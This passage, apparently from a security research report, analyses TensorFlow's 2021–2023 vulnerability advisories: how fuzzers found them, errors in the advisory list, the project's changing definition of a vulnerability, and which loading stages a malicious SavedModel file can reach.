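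ConFL instead reads the C++ source code. It traces each argument to the conditions that test it, such as those inside `OP_REQUIRES`, and collects them as rules. It then generates arguments that obey the rules but contain edge-case values such as zeros and very large integers. In the decision-tree operation, these arguments passed the checks and exposed an out-of-bounds read. The kernel used node numbers from the caller as indices into another tensor without checking that they were in range.

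Liu and colleagues compared ConFL with random generation by Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python programs. Each tool generated 10,000 inputs for each of 1,266 operations. About 28% of ConFL's inputs led to a normal finish or a crash, compared with 5% of those from Atheris.

The rules that ConFL collected also show which checks TensorFlow's programmers tended to write. Of 1,519 rules about valid arguments, 837 concern the rank of a single argument, and only 281 relate one argument to another. The old FusedBatchNormGrad kernel fits this pattern, as it had five rank checks but did not compare sizes.

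Liu and colleagues attribute 84 TensorFlow flaws to ConFL, each with its own CVE. That leaves about 70 of the AIVul Team's advisories with no published account of how the team found the flaws. They include most or all of the team's 43 advisories for TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices that has its own model format and kernels. ConFL probably didn't find those flaws, because it works through the Python interface and mainly tests raw operations.

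Baidu's researchers fuzzed whole models with a tool they presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in November 2021 (Feng, Chen and colleagues, *AIModel-Mutator*, 2021). The contributors include Yakun Zhang and Ying Wang, who are named on most of Baidu's advisories. Random changes to a saved_model.pb file usually stop TensorFlow from loading it, so the tool loads the graph first, then changes its operations, shapes and values while keeping connected nodes compatible. It favours empty tensors and small ranks, since a large rank usually fails a check immediately.

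The tool found six new flaws in TensorFlow 2.4.3. Feng and Hu (2021) call at least four of them "deep" in their talk abstract, meaning that they appear only in a particular context inside a model. A fuzzer that calls one function at a time would have to build that context from scratch. TFSA-2021-168, a use of uninitialised memory, may be one of the six, since the list credits it to Qian Feng of Baidu.

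Most of Baidu's reports can't be attributed to this tool, however. Arch Linux lists the flaws in the May 2021 batch, 74 of them Baidu's, as affecting versions before 2.4.2, so they were not among the new flaws in 2.4.3. The talk doesn't cover how the team found those 74, so crediting them to fuzzing would be a guess. It is also unclear how Tencent found the flaws in its early reports.

In 2020, Shuaike Dong of the payment company Alipay reported one flaw in how TensorFlow handled constants in SavedModels. That June, *Tensorflow v2.0 compilation and fuzzing part 2* (dongshuaike, 2020) described how to test TensorFlow with the general-purpose fuzzer libFuzzer. The name suggests that this is the same person, and if so, Dong likely found the flaw by fuzzing.

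Several academic groups built fuzzers or similar tools. A group at Brown University built IvySyn, and Christou and colleagues attribute 39 CVEs to it. Zizhuang Deng, credited with two advisories in 2022, helped develop a different approach, which involves running equivalent functions in six machine-learning frameworks and looking for inconsistent behaviour (Deng, 2023). This can reveal a mistake even when nothing crashes.

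Researchers also used old flaws to look for new ones. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) analysed 447 past vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, another machine-learning framework, and derived 18 rules for constructing malformed inputs. Some later advisories may therefore resemble earlier ones because researchers were searching for similar flaws.

Google fuzzed TensorFlow as well. A blog post by TensorFlow (2021) explains how to write a fuzzer in Python and run it through OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Arch Linux's entry for CVE-2021-29619, a crash that Google discovered internally, mentions fuzzing. Most of the flaws Google found internally have no stated method of discovery.

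### What the titles describe

The table below counts each of the 370 titles from 2021 and 2022 once, under the first kind of failure it mentions. Titles with "FPE" (floating-point exception) count as division by zero. Despite its name, operating systems also use this signal for integer division by zero.

| First failure in the title | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access, use after free or other bad memory access | 59 | 23 |
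| Null pointer | 33 | 8 |
| Division by zero | 46 | 6 |
| CHECK failure or other abort | 15 | 61 |
| Integer overflow | 11 | 18 |
| Crash of another or unstated kind | 12 | 26 |
| Missing validation or undefined behaviour | 18 | 21 |
| Exhausted resources or a hang | 4 | 5 |
| Neither a memory flaw nor a crash | 2 | 2 |

Sorting advisories by title is imprecise. TFSA-2022-077 counts as a crash because its title begins with "Segfault", although the title also mentions an out-of-bounds write. "Missing validation" describes a cause that could lead to almost any of the other failures. The count in the first row is therefore probably too low.

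CHECK failures rose from 15 in 2021 to 61 in 2022, while divisions by zero fell from 46 to 6. The change of reporters probably explains part of this. None of the AIVul Team's 20 advisory titles in 2022 begins with a CHECK failure, but all ten from the Beijing Institute of Technology do, as do ten of the 18 from Singapore Management University. Divisions by zero may also have fallen partly because the 2021 releases fixed dozens of them. The titles alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

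A second count groups the same titles by the part of TensorFlow that contained the flaw. "Graph handling and compilers" covers code that loads, rewrites or compiles a graph before the kernels run.

| Part of TensorFlow | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | 154 | 117 |
| TensorFlow Lite | 33 | 12 |
| Graph handling and compilers | 8 | 35 |
| Other | 5 | 6 |

Some titles, especially those about shape inference, could go in more than one row, but kernels clearly account for most of the flaws (271 of 370). The 45 flaws in TensorFlow Lite concern a different kind of model file, so they are not evidence about SavedModels.

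Google's staff found most of the 2022 flaws in graph handling and compilers, including several in Grappler, the graph optimiser. Outside researchers had concentrated on operations, which they could call one by one from Python. The 2021 count of graph and compiler flaws may therefore be small only because few people had examined the graph code.

Four of the 370 are neither memory flaws nor crashes:

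- TFSA-2021-152 allowed arbitrary code execution through YAML, a text format. Some programs that read YAML will create any Python object that the file asks for.
- TFSA-2021-167 and TFSA-2022-060 are code injections in saved_model_cli, the command-line tool for inspecting SavedModels. In a code injection, a program treats text from an attacker as code and runs it.
- TFSA-2022-027 concerns insecure temporary files.

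The first three could let an attacker run code without any mistake in a kernel.

### Errors and gaps in the list

Seven titles appear twice in the list, but a repeated title can cover separate flaws, as it does for FractionalAvgPoolGrad and SobolSample.

TFSA-2023-011 and TFSA-2023-013 are the clearest duplicates. They have the same title, reporter and affected versions, and both describe a division error in TensorListSplit. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* has only one entry for the error.

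GitLab's catalogue also contains two flaws from 2023 that the project's list omits. One is a null dereference in LookupTableImportV2, which fills a lookup table. The other is a CHECK failure in a model with a Convolution3DTranspose layer, when the input has a dimension of zero. These two account for the difference between GitLab's 21 entries for the year and the project's 19, once the duplicate is removed from the project's list. Someone may have entered the second TensorListSplit row by mistake, meaning to enter LookupTableImportV2.

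A later flaw, CVE-2023-33976, is also missing. CVE Find's *Google TensorFlow 2.4.3* lists it as a crash in the `upper_bound` function when a tensor doesn't have rank 2. The CVE entry appeared in July 2024, although its number dates from 2023.

The affected-version column also appears to contain errors. Every row for 2023 gives "<= 2.12.0", which includes version 2.12.0, but GitLab records that release as containing the fixes. The rows for the 2.10.0 and 2.11.0 batches have the same problem. An older copy of TensorFlow's list also had "<= 2.5.0" in rows that now have "< 2.5.0", so somebody evidently corrected the earlier rows but not the later ones.

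Even the corrected rows can mislead, because the project also adds fixes to older releases. According to Arch Linux, version 2.4.2 already had the fixes for the May 2021 batch, but it would appear vulnerable to all of those flaws because it is below 2.5.0. A company that checks its systems against this column alone could therefore raise false alarms.

### Why other totals differ

The figure from Christou and colleagues, more than 280 CVEs in 2021 and 2022, is well below the list's 370 advisories. The likely reason is timing. Their paper dates from 2022 and takes the number from CVE Details, a website that compiles statistics on vulnerabilities. Up to version 2.9.0, the project's list had

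200 + 59 + 25 = 284

advisories for the two years. The 2.10.0 and 2.11.0 batches later added 59 and 27, which brings the total to 370. Christou and colleagues also describe their whole figure as memory-safety issues, but the 284 include the YAML, code-injection and temporary-file flaws.

Counting CVEs for all of 2021 and 2022 gives nearly the same total as counting advisories. The tracking site stack.watch lists 201 for 2021 and 164 for 2022 on its Google Tensorflow page, or 365 altogether. The two totals are unlikely to match exactly, because the site sorts CVEs by publication date and some advisories have no CVE of their own.

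*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an increase from 34 vulnerabilities in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. The last two numbers appear to be running totals. The yearly CVE counts on stack.watch are 7 for 2019, 35 for 2020 and 201 for 2021, which add up to 243. Adding its 164 for 2022 gives 407. The figure of 34 seems to be for 2020 alone, so comparing it with 243 exaggerates the increase.

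Liu and colleagues report that TensorFlow had 432 CVEs by 2023. The project's list also has 432 numbered rows, so they probably counted advisories.

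## Two views of what the record means

Under its present security policy, the TensorFlow project would no longer count many of the flaws it announced in 2021 and 2022 as vulnerabilities. Several of the groups that found them still would, because they treat every operation that can receive an attacker's input as attack surface, the parts of a program that accept outside data and so give an attacker a way in. The project regards a model as a program, so in its view a person who runs a stranger's model has already let the stranger's code onto the machine, and a memory error in a kernel changes little.

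### Every operation as attack surface

Christou and colleagues give the most explicit version of the attack-surface view in their threat model for IvySyn, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The attacker triggers memory errors in a framework's kernels to change the stored addresses that a program uses to find its code or data.

An attacker can exploit these flaws without direct access to TensorFlow by targeting a "wrapper" application, a product that runs TensorFlow internally and passes user input to it. The paper's "canonical example" is Watson Discovery, IBM's software for searching and analysing documents. A user sends the product a malformed request, the product passes it to TensorFlow, and a kernel without the right check reads or writes the wrong memory.

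Christou and colleagues base the example on IBM's warnings to customers. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 10 June 2022 lists 25 TensorFlow flaws under Watson Discovery. Many involve missing checks in single operations such as LSTMBlockCell and QuantizedConv2D. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 28 June 2023 lists another 18. IBM describes all 18 as exploitable by a remote attacker and gives one, a heap overflow, a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

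IBM, however, says only that the product contains a vulnerable version of TensorFlow. It doesn't trace a path from a user's request to any of these kernels. For 24 of the 25 flaws in the 2022 bulletin, all except the one in EditDistance, it also assumes that the attacker already has an account on the machine. Christou and colleagues quote a phrase about an attacker who sends a specially crafted request, but the only entry that matches it exactly concerns the command-line tool saved_model_cli, not a kernel.

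IvySyn doesn't automate complete attacks on applications, and Christou and colleagues don't think it needs to. Other tools that search libraries for memory errors don't necessarily work out how an attacker could exploit each application either. A repair in the library protects every application that uses it, including those that nobody has examined. Liu and colleagues write that machine-learning systems at thousands of companies depend on TensorFlow, and they warn that memory flaws in such frameworks can leak sensitive information or let an attacker run code.

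Christou and colleagues also think attackers can reach undocumented functions, because the bindings behind `tf.raw_ops` are public, "giving an attacker direct access to exploitable vulnerabilities" in the kernels. They accept that the attacker's identity varies. Model developers can call the functions themselves, while an end user can trigger a flaw only if the application passes the right part of the user's input to the right operation.

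Baidu's researchers considered a different victim, someone who downloads a model. In their 2021 talk, Feng and colleagues compared model repositories to app stores and said that small businesses often download an existing model, train it further on their own data, and build a product on it. An "evil developer" could supply a model that attacks such a business even when every input is normal.

On this view, the flaws matter even though many of them need absurd arguments that non-malicious programs rarely produce, which is why one of the slides has the slogan "Any trivial bugs inside AI frameworks are dangerous!" On the same slide, the speakers label the threat of malicious models an open question, so they evidently knew that not everyone accepted it.

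Flaws that only stop the process also matter on this view. IvySyn found one in DeleteSessionTensor, an operation that removes a stored tensor, where an input of the wrong shape caused an abort. Christou and colleagues concede that such a flaw may not let an attacker read or change memory, but they argue that it is still important because TensorFlow's security team promptly fixed similar flaws and assigned CVEs to them. Of the 39 CVEs the group received, 22 were for aborts.

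The project's practice at the time supports this argument. In May 2021 it issued an advisory for a CHECK failure in AddManySparseToTensorsMap, an operation that stores sparse tensors, which list only their non-zero values. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29523 (GCVE-0-2021-29523)* (2021), the kernel built a new shape from dimensions supplied by the caller, using code that contains a CHECK. The advisory describes the effect as denial of service. Among the 370 titles from 2021 and 2022, 169 mention an abort, a null pointer or a division by zero before any other failure.

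The project also issued advisories for attacks that begin with a hostile model file. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 752* reproduces one about flaws fixed in version 2.8.0. The affected code converts a saved graph into a compiler's internal format and made several assumptions about the graph. An attacker who edited the SavedModel on disk to break those assumptions could crash Python and, in some cases, read or write outside a heap buffer. Fuzzing had revealed these flaws, and the project thought there might be more, which it said it would patch "as they are discovered."

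### Untrusted models as untrusted code

TensorFlow's current policy states the opposing view that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Some operations use the full permissions of the TensorFlow process to read and write files or exchange data over a network. An attacker who can put these operations into a graph doesn't need a memory error.

The project once compared running a graph to running a program in Python. A hostile Python script can delete a user's files even if Python itself has no bugs, so its author would gain little by finding a bug. In the policy, the project applies the same reasoning to the checks that eager mode skips. It expects skipping them to have little effect on security, because an attacker would have to control the model, which is "already equivalent to code execution".

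Even someone who supplies only the checkpoint, the file of trained values, may have this kind of control. In one of the project's examples, a stored variable decides whether a graph runs a harmless branch or a dangerous one, so whoever supplies the checkpoint can select the dangerous branch without changing the graph. In another, a graph builds a file path from stored text, so a malicious checkpoint can redirect it to a different file.

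The policy's remedy is a sandbox, which limits the files, network connections and other resources a process can reach. The project says there are currently no good ways to detect a malicious model, so it doesn't recommend relying on inspection. A sandbox also restricts both file-writing operations and hijacked kernels, whereas repairing one kernel removes one flaw.

Memory corruption in an operation can therefore count as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". Each part of this test excludes something:

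- "Benign" rules out flaws that only a model's author can trigger, such as the double free in fractional pooling. The out-of-bounds read in the candidate sampler might pass, if a real model took its labels from users.
- The policy doesn't define "production-grade". It presumably excludes models that someone built only to contain the flaw.
- The attacker must be able to exploit the corruption, so a harmless read a few bytes past a buffer wouldn't be enough.

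The project asks people who report memory corruption in models to demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's models on tfhub.dev, a site for ready-made models. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.) They must also describe who could carry out the attack, what that person would gain, and which of the policy's security assumptions the attack violates. The few lines of Python that IvySyn produces to crash a raw operation don't meet these requirements.

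The policy also excludes some inputs to non-malicious models. It lists the formats that the project considers safe to accept from strangers: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV, two kinds of raw data and protocol buffers, which TensorFlow uses for its own graph files. The list omits JPEG, the usual format for photographs. The project tells users to sandbox the processing of any unlisted format and doesn't treat flaws in parsing such formats as vulnerabilities.

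The policy also covers servers that run several customers' models side by side. Each customer who supplies a model can in effect run code on the server, and the project leaves it to the operator to isolate customers from each other. The project doesn't consider it a vulnerability in TensorFlow if one model brings down the whole server, because "models can exhaust resources in many different ways" and operators can use rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server. Removing one faulty CHECK wouldn't protect the server, since a customer could still stop it with a model that fills its memory.

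### How the policy changed

In an earlier version of the policy, the TensorFlow project already described models as programs and told users always to run untrusted ones in a sandbox. But it still counted flaws that only a hostile model could trigger as vulnerabilities if they made an operation do something outside its specification. A flaw that let an attacker run machine code through MatMul, which multiplies matrices, was therefore a vulnerability, while FileWriter writing a file was not, because that is what FileWriter is meant to do.

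The project applied the same test to denial of service. A careless use of `tf.tile`, which repeats a tensor, can request more memory than the machine has. If TensorFlow reported the failure cleanly, the project didn't consider it a vulnerability in the library, though it might consider it one in a service that couldn't handle the error. But the project did not allow TensorFlow "to access memory it does not own, or to terminate in an unclean way", and treated any bug that made it do so as a vulnerability. A failed CHECK ends the process uncleanly, which probably explains why so many of the advisories concern crashes.

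The table applies the general rules of each version to six cases and shows which ones count as vulnerabilities in TensorFlow.

| Case | Earlier policy | Present policy |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a file with an operation made for that purpose | no | no |
| A model requests too much memory and gets an error message | no | no |
| A hostile model makes MatMul run the attacker's machine code | yes | only if an attacker can do the same through an honest model |
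| A hostile model triggers a CHECK failure | yes | no |
| A user's GIF corrupts memory in an honest model | yes | yes, if the attacker can exploit it |
| A user's video corrupts memory in an honest model | yes | no, since video is not a listed format |

TensorFlow's source code contained the earlier definition of a vulnerability by 26 November 2019. TensorFlow had adopted the present rules by May 2024, and they were unchanged in June 2026. It probably switched in 2023 or early 2024, because its 2023 advisories still include a segmentation fault in an operation that prints tensors and a division error in AvgPoolGrad.

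The maintainers don't explain in the new text why they changed the definition. Their remarks about eager mode and shared servers justify the new rules but would also have applied in 2021. Workload may have contributed, though the maintainers don't mention it as a reason. For each confirmed flaw, the earlier policy required an advisory, repairs to every release up to a year old where possible, and a warning to any outside service known to need one. The project had a small security team and published 370 advisories in two years. The current policy doesn't commit the project to repairing older releases.

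Later crash reports also suggest a change in practice. An April 2024 report to huntr, a site that pays for reports of software flaws, described a floating-point exception in `tf.nn.max_pool3d`. The site lists the report as "informative", which usually means that it is useful but doesn't describe a vulnerability. A similar error in AvgPoolGrad had received its own advisory a year earlier. The maintainers may not have chosen the "informative" label, however.

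The break was not complete, because the public CVE entry for the crash in `upper_bound`, CVE-2023-33976, appeared after the new rules were in place. Safety CLI's *PyPi* (2024), a page in a commercial vulnerability database, dates the fix to 30 May 2023. The database's staff had noticed that the CVE entry was still unpublished, so the delay may have been an oversight.

The new policy also weakens the argument by Christou and colleagues, who cited the project's CVEs as a sign that crashes matter. The project no longer treats a crash as a vulnerability if only a hostile model can cause it.

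### The four questions that divide the two views

Part of the disagreement is about the word "vulnerability". The policy determines which flaws the project handles as security issues. A flaw that doesn't qualify can still corrupt memory, and the maintainers can still fix it as an ordinary bug.

The two views also agree about some attacks. If a user's PNG image let an attacker exploit a memory error in an honest production model, the flaw would count as a vulnerability under both. Watson Discovery could be such a case, but the two sides disagree about who should have to prove it. Christou and colleagues want the library repaired whether or not anyone has found a request that exploits the flaw, while the project asks for a demonstration first. The project's policy excludes attacks by Baidu's hostile author, even if they are demonstrated.

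Beyond that, the choice between the views depends largely on four questions of fact.

1. Can a model file alone reach a flawed operation? IvySyn demonstrates flaws with Python code, and anyone who can run Python on a machine can already do much worse. The attack-surface view needs the same bad arguments to work from inside a saved graph, where shape inference may reject them. Feng and colleagues generated models for 66 known CVEs, so at least some do.

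2. How severe are the flaws? If nearly all of them only stop the process, the project's view of denial of service settles most of the record. The severity of a single flaw can be hard to agree on. Christou and colleagues describe the one in EditDistance as a memory write that an attacker can steer, whereas IBM lists it as a denial of service with a score of 5.5.

3. What do the flaws add for an attacker who already controls the graph? They add little if the graph can use file and network operations freely, and *My model is malware to you*, a study of attacks through ordinary TensorFlow functions, supports the project on this point. They could add much more if the user allows only a short list of apparently harmless operations. The earlier policy called such a list possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox.

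4. Do many flaws remain? The project's numbered advisories stop in 2023, but its definition of a vulnerability changed at about the same time, so the silence could have either cause. Christou and colleagues had found 61 new flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch, a total they considered surprisingly large for such heavily tested code. More recently, *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reported 13 new bugs across TensorFlow, PyTorch and a third framework, PaddlePaddle.

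## Can a model file alone reach a flawed operator?

A model file alone can reach a flawed operator in many cases. TensorFlow's native code processes the model author's data at several points before any user sends a request, and the project has patched flaws at each of these points. But most public demonstrations start from Python, and some would fail if someone moved the same arguments into a stored graph. Whether a model file alone can reach a given flaw depends on when the bad value becomes available to TensorFlow and which checks have run by then.

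### Loading and the first call

TensorFlow's documentation for `tf.saved_model.load` has an example that loads a model, then calls one of its functions. Some people only load a model, for instance to list its signatures or copy its trained values. A flaw that TensorFlow reaches during loading can harm them too.

In load.py, the Python file that implements that function, TensorFlow (2018) first rebuilds the functions stored in the graph file, then recreates objects such as variables and lookup tables, restores their trained values, and finally runs any initialisers. Grappler and the kernels of the model's main function don't run until someone calls the main function.

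| Stage | When | What the author chooses | A patched flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | loading | the records for nodes, attributes and constants | stack overflow in ParseAttrValue (TFSA-2021-103) |
| Shape inference | loading | operations, attributes and constant shapes | out-of-bounds read for ReverseSequence (TFSA-2022-002) |
| Restoring values | loading | the checkpoint | missing validation of the file format (TFSA-2021-193) |
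| Initialisation | loading | functions that prepare tables and other resources | null dereference in LookupTableImportV2 |
| Grappler | first call | the whole graph | out-of-bounds write (TFSA-2022-032) |
| Kernels | every call | every attribute and most inputs | double free in fractional pooling (TFSA-2023-003) |

The programmers who wrote the loader expected its files to come from TensorFlow's own saving code. If the loader finds objects that depend on each other in a circle, it stops with an error that asks users to make sure they aren't modifying the SavedModel by hand. According to a comment in the code, such a circle shouldn't occur because there is "already a validation for cycles when saving". The loader repeats this check, but any rule that only the saving code enforces offers no protection, because an attacker can write the file without using that code.

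### Parsing

The records in saved_model.pb can be nested. An attribute can contain a tensor, and a tensor of type variant can contain further tensors. Code that reads such a record usually calls itself once for each level. Every unfinished call uses space on the stack, a block of memory typically a few megabytes long. A record with enough levels fills the stack and crashes the process.

ParseAttrValue, a C++ function that reads attribute values, could overflow the stack when given nested tensors. MITRE's *Stack overflow in `ParseAttrValue` with nested tensors* (2021) classifies the flaw as uncontrolled recursion and rates its effect on availability as low. OSV's *CVE-2021-29615* (2021) rates that effect as high, which gives a severity score of 5.5.

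The flaw in ParseAttrValue is a weak example of one that a model file can reach. The function reads attributes written as text, but saved_model.pb normally stores them in binary form, so loading an ordinary SavedModel may never call it. The advisory mentions only a "specially crafted input" and doesn't specify where that input comes from.

TensorFlow's advisory list has better examples. The title of TFSA-2020-010 attributes segmentation faults to incomplete validation of constant nodes in the SavedModel format. TFSA-2022-033 covers a CHECK failure when TensorFlow decodes an invalid stored tensor. TFSA-2022-054 covers a stack overflow caused by a function in the graph that calls itself. A model's author can write these nodes, tensors and functions directly.

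### Shape inference

TensorFlow runs shape functions as it adds nodes to a rebuilt graph, so they process the model author's attributes during loading. One belongs to ReverseSequence, an operation that reverses the first few elements of each sequence in a batch but not the padding after them. Its `batch_dim` attribute specifies which tensor dimension separates one sequence from the next.

The shape function checked that `batch_dim` didn't exceed the rank of the input, but it didn't check for negative values, according to OSV's *CVE-2022-21728* (2022). TensorFlow often accepts small negative numbers here because, as in Python, they count back from the end. For a tensor of rank 2, −1 means the second dimension and −2 the first. Given anything lower, the shape function read heap memory before the start of the list of dimensions. OSV gives the flaw a score of 8.1 and rates its effect on confidentiality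 as high.

The advisory's demonstration, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3121* (2026), puts the call inside a `tf.function`, which makes TensorFlow build a graph. A SavedModel can also trigger this flaw, and loading the model should be enough. A plain eager call couldn't trigger it, because it would skip the shape function.

Eight advisory titles mention shape inference, which checks the model but is also native code that processes it. Running shape inference therefore blocks some bad graphs and exposes TensorFlow to others.

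### Restoring the trained values

The native code that reads a checkpoint has to match each stored block of bytes with a type and a shape. CERT.dk's *GHSA-7pxj-m4jf-r6h2* (2021), a copy of the project's advisory in a Danish vulnerability database, reports that this code didn't validate the file format properly. An attacker who could change a saved checkpoint could cause integer overflows, segmentation faults, CHECK failures and undefined behaviour, where the C++ standard doesn't limit what the program may do.

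Four code changes fixed the flaw. According to Wiz's *CVE-2021-41203*, a summary by a cloud security company, the problems included:

- a buffer overflow when the file contained too little data for a tensor
- crashes when part of a tensor had an unsupported type
- undefined behaviour when the reader parsed a shape without verifying it first.

The first of these resembles the size mismatches inside kernels, except that one of the sizes comes from a file.

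In this attack, an attacker could leave the graph unchanged and replace only the files in the variables folder, which the loader reads by default. A caller can skip reading these files with the `experimental_skip_checkpoint` option, but most people load a model for its trained values.

Qihoo 360's AIVul Team reported related flaws in the operations that restore tensors, a null dereference and an out-of-bounds read on the heap (TFSA-2021-113).

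### Initialisers run during loading

Some objects need more than stored numbers before a model can use them. For example, a lookup table that turns words into numbers starts out empty, so the model has to contain a function that fills it.

After restoring the checkpoint, the loader calls `_initialize` on each recreated object that it classes as a resource, including lookup tables. The model file can supply this function. In eager mode, the default in TensorFlow 2, the call runs the stored function immediately. If the surrounding program is building a graph instead, the loader adds the initialiser to a list for the program to run later.

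Loading a model in TensorFlow 2 can execute operations before the user calls anything. The model's author chooses these operations and their arguments. If a flawed kernel accepts the arguments it gets from a stored graph, the author can trigger it by putting its operation in an initialiser.

LookupTableImportV2, the operation that fills lookup tables, would naturally appear in an initialiser. GitLab records that it dereferenced a null pointer if the `values` argument was a single number instead of a list. The entry describes a call to the raw operation, but in a graph, a shape function might reject the same argument.

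Servers often use TensorFlow's C++ loader instead. According to TensorFlow's SavedModel documentation, this loader returns a bundle containing the graph and a session, which runs the graph and holds the restored variables. The loader also looks for an initialisation operation named in the file, and the function that does this, `GetInitOp`, had a null dereference (TFSA-2022-040).

### When Grappler runs kernels

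Grappler optimises graphs "automatically before execution", according to a TensorFlow guide, so it starts on a loaded model's main function when someone first calls that function.

Grappler's constant folding step looks for nodes whose inputs are all constants, computes their results and puts them in the graph as new constants. The guide's example multiplies a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix by itself 50 times, adds a number from the user, and returns the average. The multiplications don't depend on the user's number, so Grappler can do them in advance. After the first call, the function takes 0.8 milliseconds with folding and 1.9 without it.

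To fold a node, Grappler parses the constants stored in the model, constructs the operation's kernel, and calls `Compute` on the CPU. TensorFlow's advisory list includes a CHECK failure in constant folding, which Google's staff found (TFSA-2022-053).

If all the arguments of a flawed operation are constants, constant folding can run its kernel before any kernel that needs the user's data. In the model's main function, folding happens at the start of the first call, so it doesn't make loading that function dangerous. But the loader itself calls an initialiser, which is also a stored function, so folding can happen there during loading.

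Two other steps affect which kernels run. Pruning removes nodes that have no effect on the output, so a flawed operation in an unused part of the graph may never run. This hardly restricts a hostile author, who can connect the flawed operation to the output. The remapper replaces common groups of nodes with a single "fused" kernel that does the same work faster. The kernel that runs may therefore belong to an operation that the file doesn't name, which makes it harder to judge a model from its list of operations.

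### The flaws inside Grappler

Grappler also contains faulty code of its own. TFSA-2022-032 concerns `SetUnknownShape`, a function Grappler uses while working out shapes. An operation can have several outputs, which the graph refers to by number. The function used an output number as the position in an array at which to store a shape, without checking that the operation had that many outputs.

GitLab's *CVE-2022-23566* (2022) gives this flaw a score of 8.8 and describes it as "a write primitive", a dependable way for an attacker to change memory. However, the code printed in the advisory accesses the array through a method named `at`, which in C++'s standard containers raises an error if the position is out of range. If the array is one of those containers, an out-of-range position would probably stop the process before it wrote anything.

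It is also unclear whether a stored graph could supply the bad number. When TensorFlow builds a graph, before Grappler starts, it normally rejects a node that refers to a nonexistent output. Google found the flaw internally, and the advisory doesn't include a model that triggers it.

A later flaw, TFSA-2022-167, was in the code that prepares stored functions for Grappler. GitLab attributes it to a mismatch between the sizes of a function's inputs and outputs. The project's advisory title mentions an out-of-bounds write, but GitLab's text describes a read or a crash. Seven advisory titles name Grappler, and Google's staff found the flaws in all seven.

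After Grappler finishes, TensorFlow runs the remaining kernels. The project has reported edited SavedModels that crashed the graph converter, and Baidu's researchers generated models for 66 known CVEs. This evidence makes it hard to deny that a model file can reach some flawed native code. It is much less clear how many of the advisories apply to model files.

### Demonstrations that start from Python

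The advisory for a CHECK failure in Conv3DBackpropFilterV2, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-953* (2026), includes a typical demonstration, which imports TensorFlow and calls the operation through `tf.raw_ops` with unsuitable tensors. Python runs this call in eager mode, so the arguments bypass the checks in both the documented Python functions and the shape function.

A SavedModel also bypasses the Python checks, but not the shape function. A demonstration in eager mode therefore proves that the kernel is faulty, but the shape function might reject the same arguments in a stored graph before they reach the kernel.

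Some flaws occur only in eager mode and don't carry over to model files. In TensorFlow 1, a session could keep tensors between runs, and some operations store or fetch them. Eager mode has no session, so the session pointer was null and these operations crashed (TFSA-2020-012 and TFSA-2021-007). TFSA-2020-026 is a crash in Switch, which sends its input to one of two outputs and leaves the other empty. Graph mode can handle an empty output, but the eager code tried to use it.

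Two other flaws were in the code that connects Python to the native library. Converting a NumPy array with one dimension of zero and very large other dimensions triggered the first (TFSA-2022-146). Passing a list of quantized tensors as an attribute from Python triggered the second (TFSA-2022-152). A saved graph stores its tensors and attributes in TensorFlow's own format, so running it doesn't involve these conversions.

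Someone who can only supply a model can do little with these flaws. A Python program could still let its users trigger one, for example by converting an array whose shape they control.

### When shape inference stops a bad graph

ZeroOut, the teaching operation introduced at the start, has a shape function that requires a list. If a model feeds it a constant table with two rows and three columns, TensorFlow can read the table's shape from the file, so the shape function rejects the graph and ZeroOut's kernel never runs. In eager mode, the same table would go straight to the kernel. If the kernel had no rank check of its own, a researcher could show a crash in Python that this graph couldn't reproduce.

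The protection depends on the shape being known before the graph runs, and often it isn't. If an operation removes all the values below some threshold, the length of the result depends on how many values remain, so TensorFlow has to record the length as unknown until the graph runs. The rank can be unknown too, for instance if the graph computes a new shape and reshapes a tensor to match. In both cases the shape function has to accept the tensor.

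Bad values are harder to catch than bad shapes. A shape function can sometimes read a constant, but it can't read values that the graph computes later or that a user sends. Examples of bad values include the word numbers that caused the out-of-bounds read in the candidate samplers and the padding amounts in MirrorPadGrad, which caused an out-of-bounds access when they were too large. If the graph computes the padding amounts while it runs, only the kernel can check them.

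A shape function can read attributes from the start because their values are fixed in the file. But programmers still have to write the check, and those who forget a comparison in the kernel may also forget it in the shape function.

Shape inference therefore blocks some simple translations of a Python demonstration into a model, mainly those that depend on a constant with the wrong rank. It is much weaker against someone who designs the graph, because they control how much shape information TensorFlow has before the graph runs. The project's advice against serving models in eager mode is sensible, but graph mode doesn't make up for a missing check in a kernel.

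### Reaching a flaw through an honest model

An attacker who only sends data to someone else's model has far fewer choices, and needs a model in which ordinary input reaches a faulty kernel.

In March 2023 the project published such a case. GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) describes a model with one layer, Convolution3DTranspose, which turns a block of data into another, often larger, block and is useful for medical scans and other three-dimensional data. In the example, a valid input is a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers at each point, and the model returns a cube of the same size with two numbers at each point. If one dimension of the input is zero, a CHECK fails and stops the whole process.

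Nothing in the model is malicious. NVD's *CVE-2023-25661 Detail* describes the layer as very common in modern neural networks, and the advisory warns that an attacker could use the flaw to stop a cloud machine-learning service. The flaw's score is 6.5, entirely because of its effect on availability.

The missing check was in Conv3DBackpropInput, a kernel that most people would associate with training. TensorFlow also uses it for transposed convolution, which does the same calculation as the gradient of an ordinary convolution with respect to its input. A benign model can therefore send user data to this gradient kernel even if it never trains. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-25661*, the repair adds a test for zero dimensions to the kernel and makes it return early.

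The same kernels had already mishandled empty tensors. NVD's *CVE-2021-29522 Detail* describes how the Conv3DBackprop operations split their work into portions and divided by a number that became zero if an input was empty. The project fixed this flaw in version 2.5.0, almost two years earlier, but the fix didn't address every problem that an empty input could cause.

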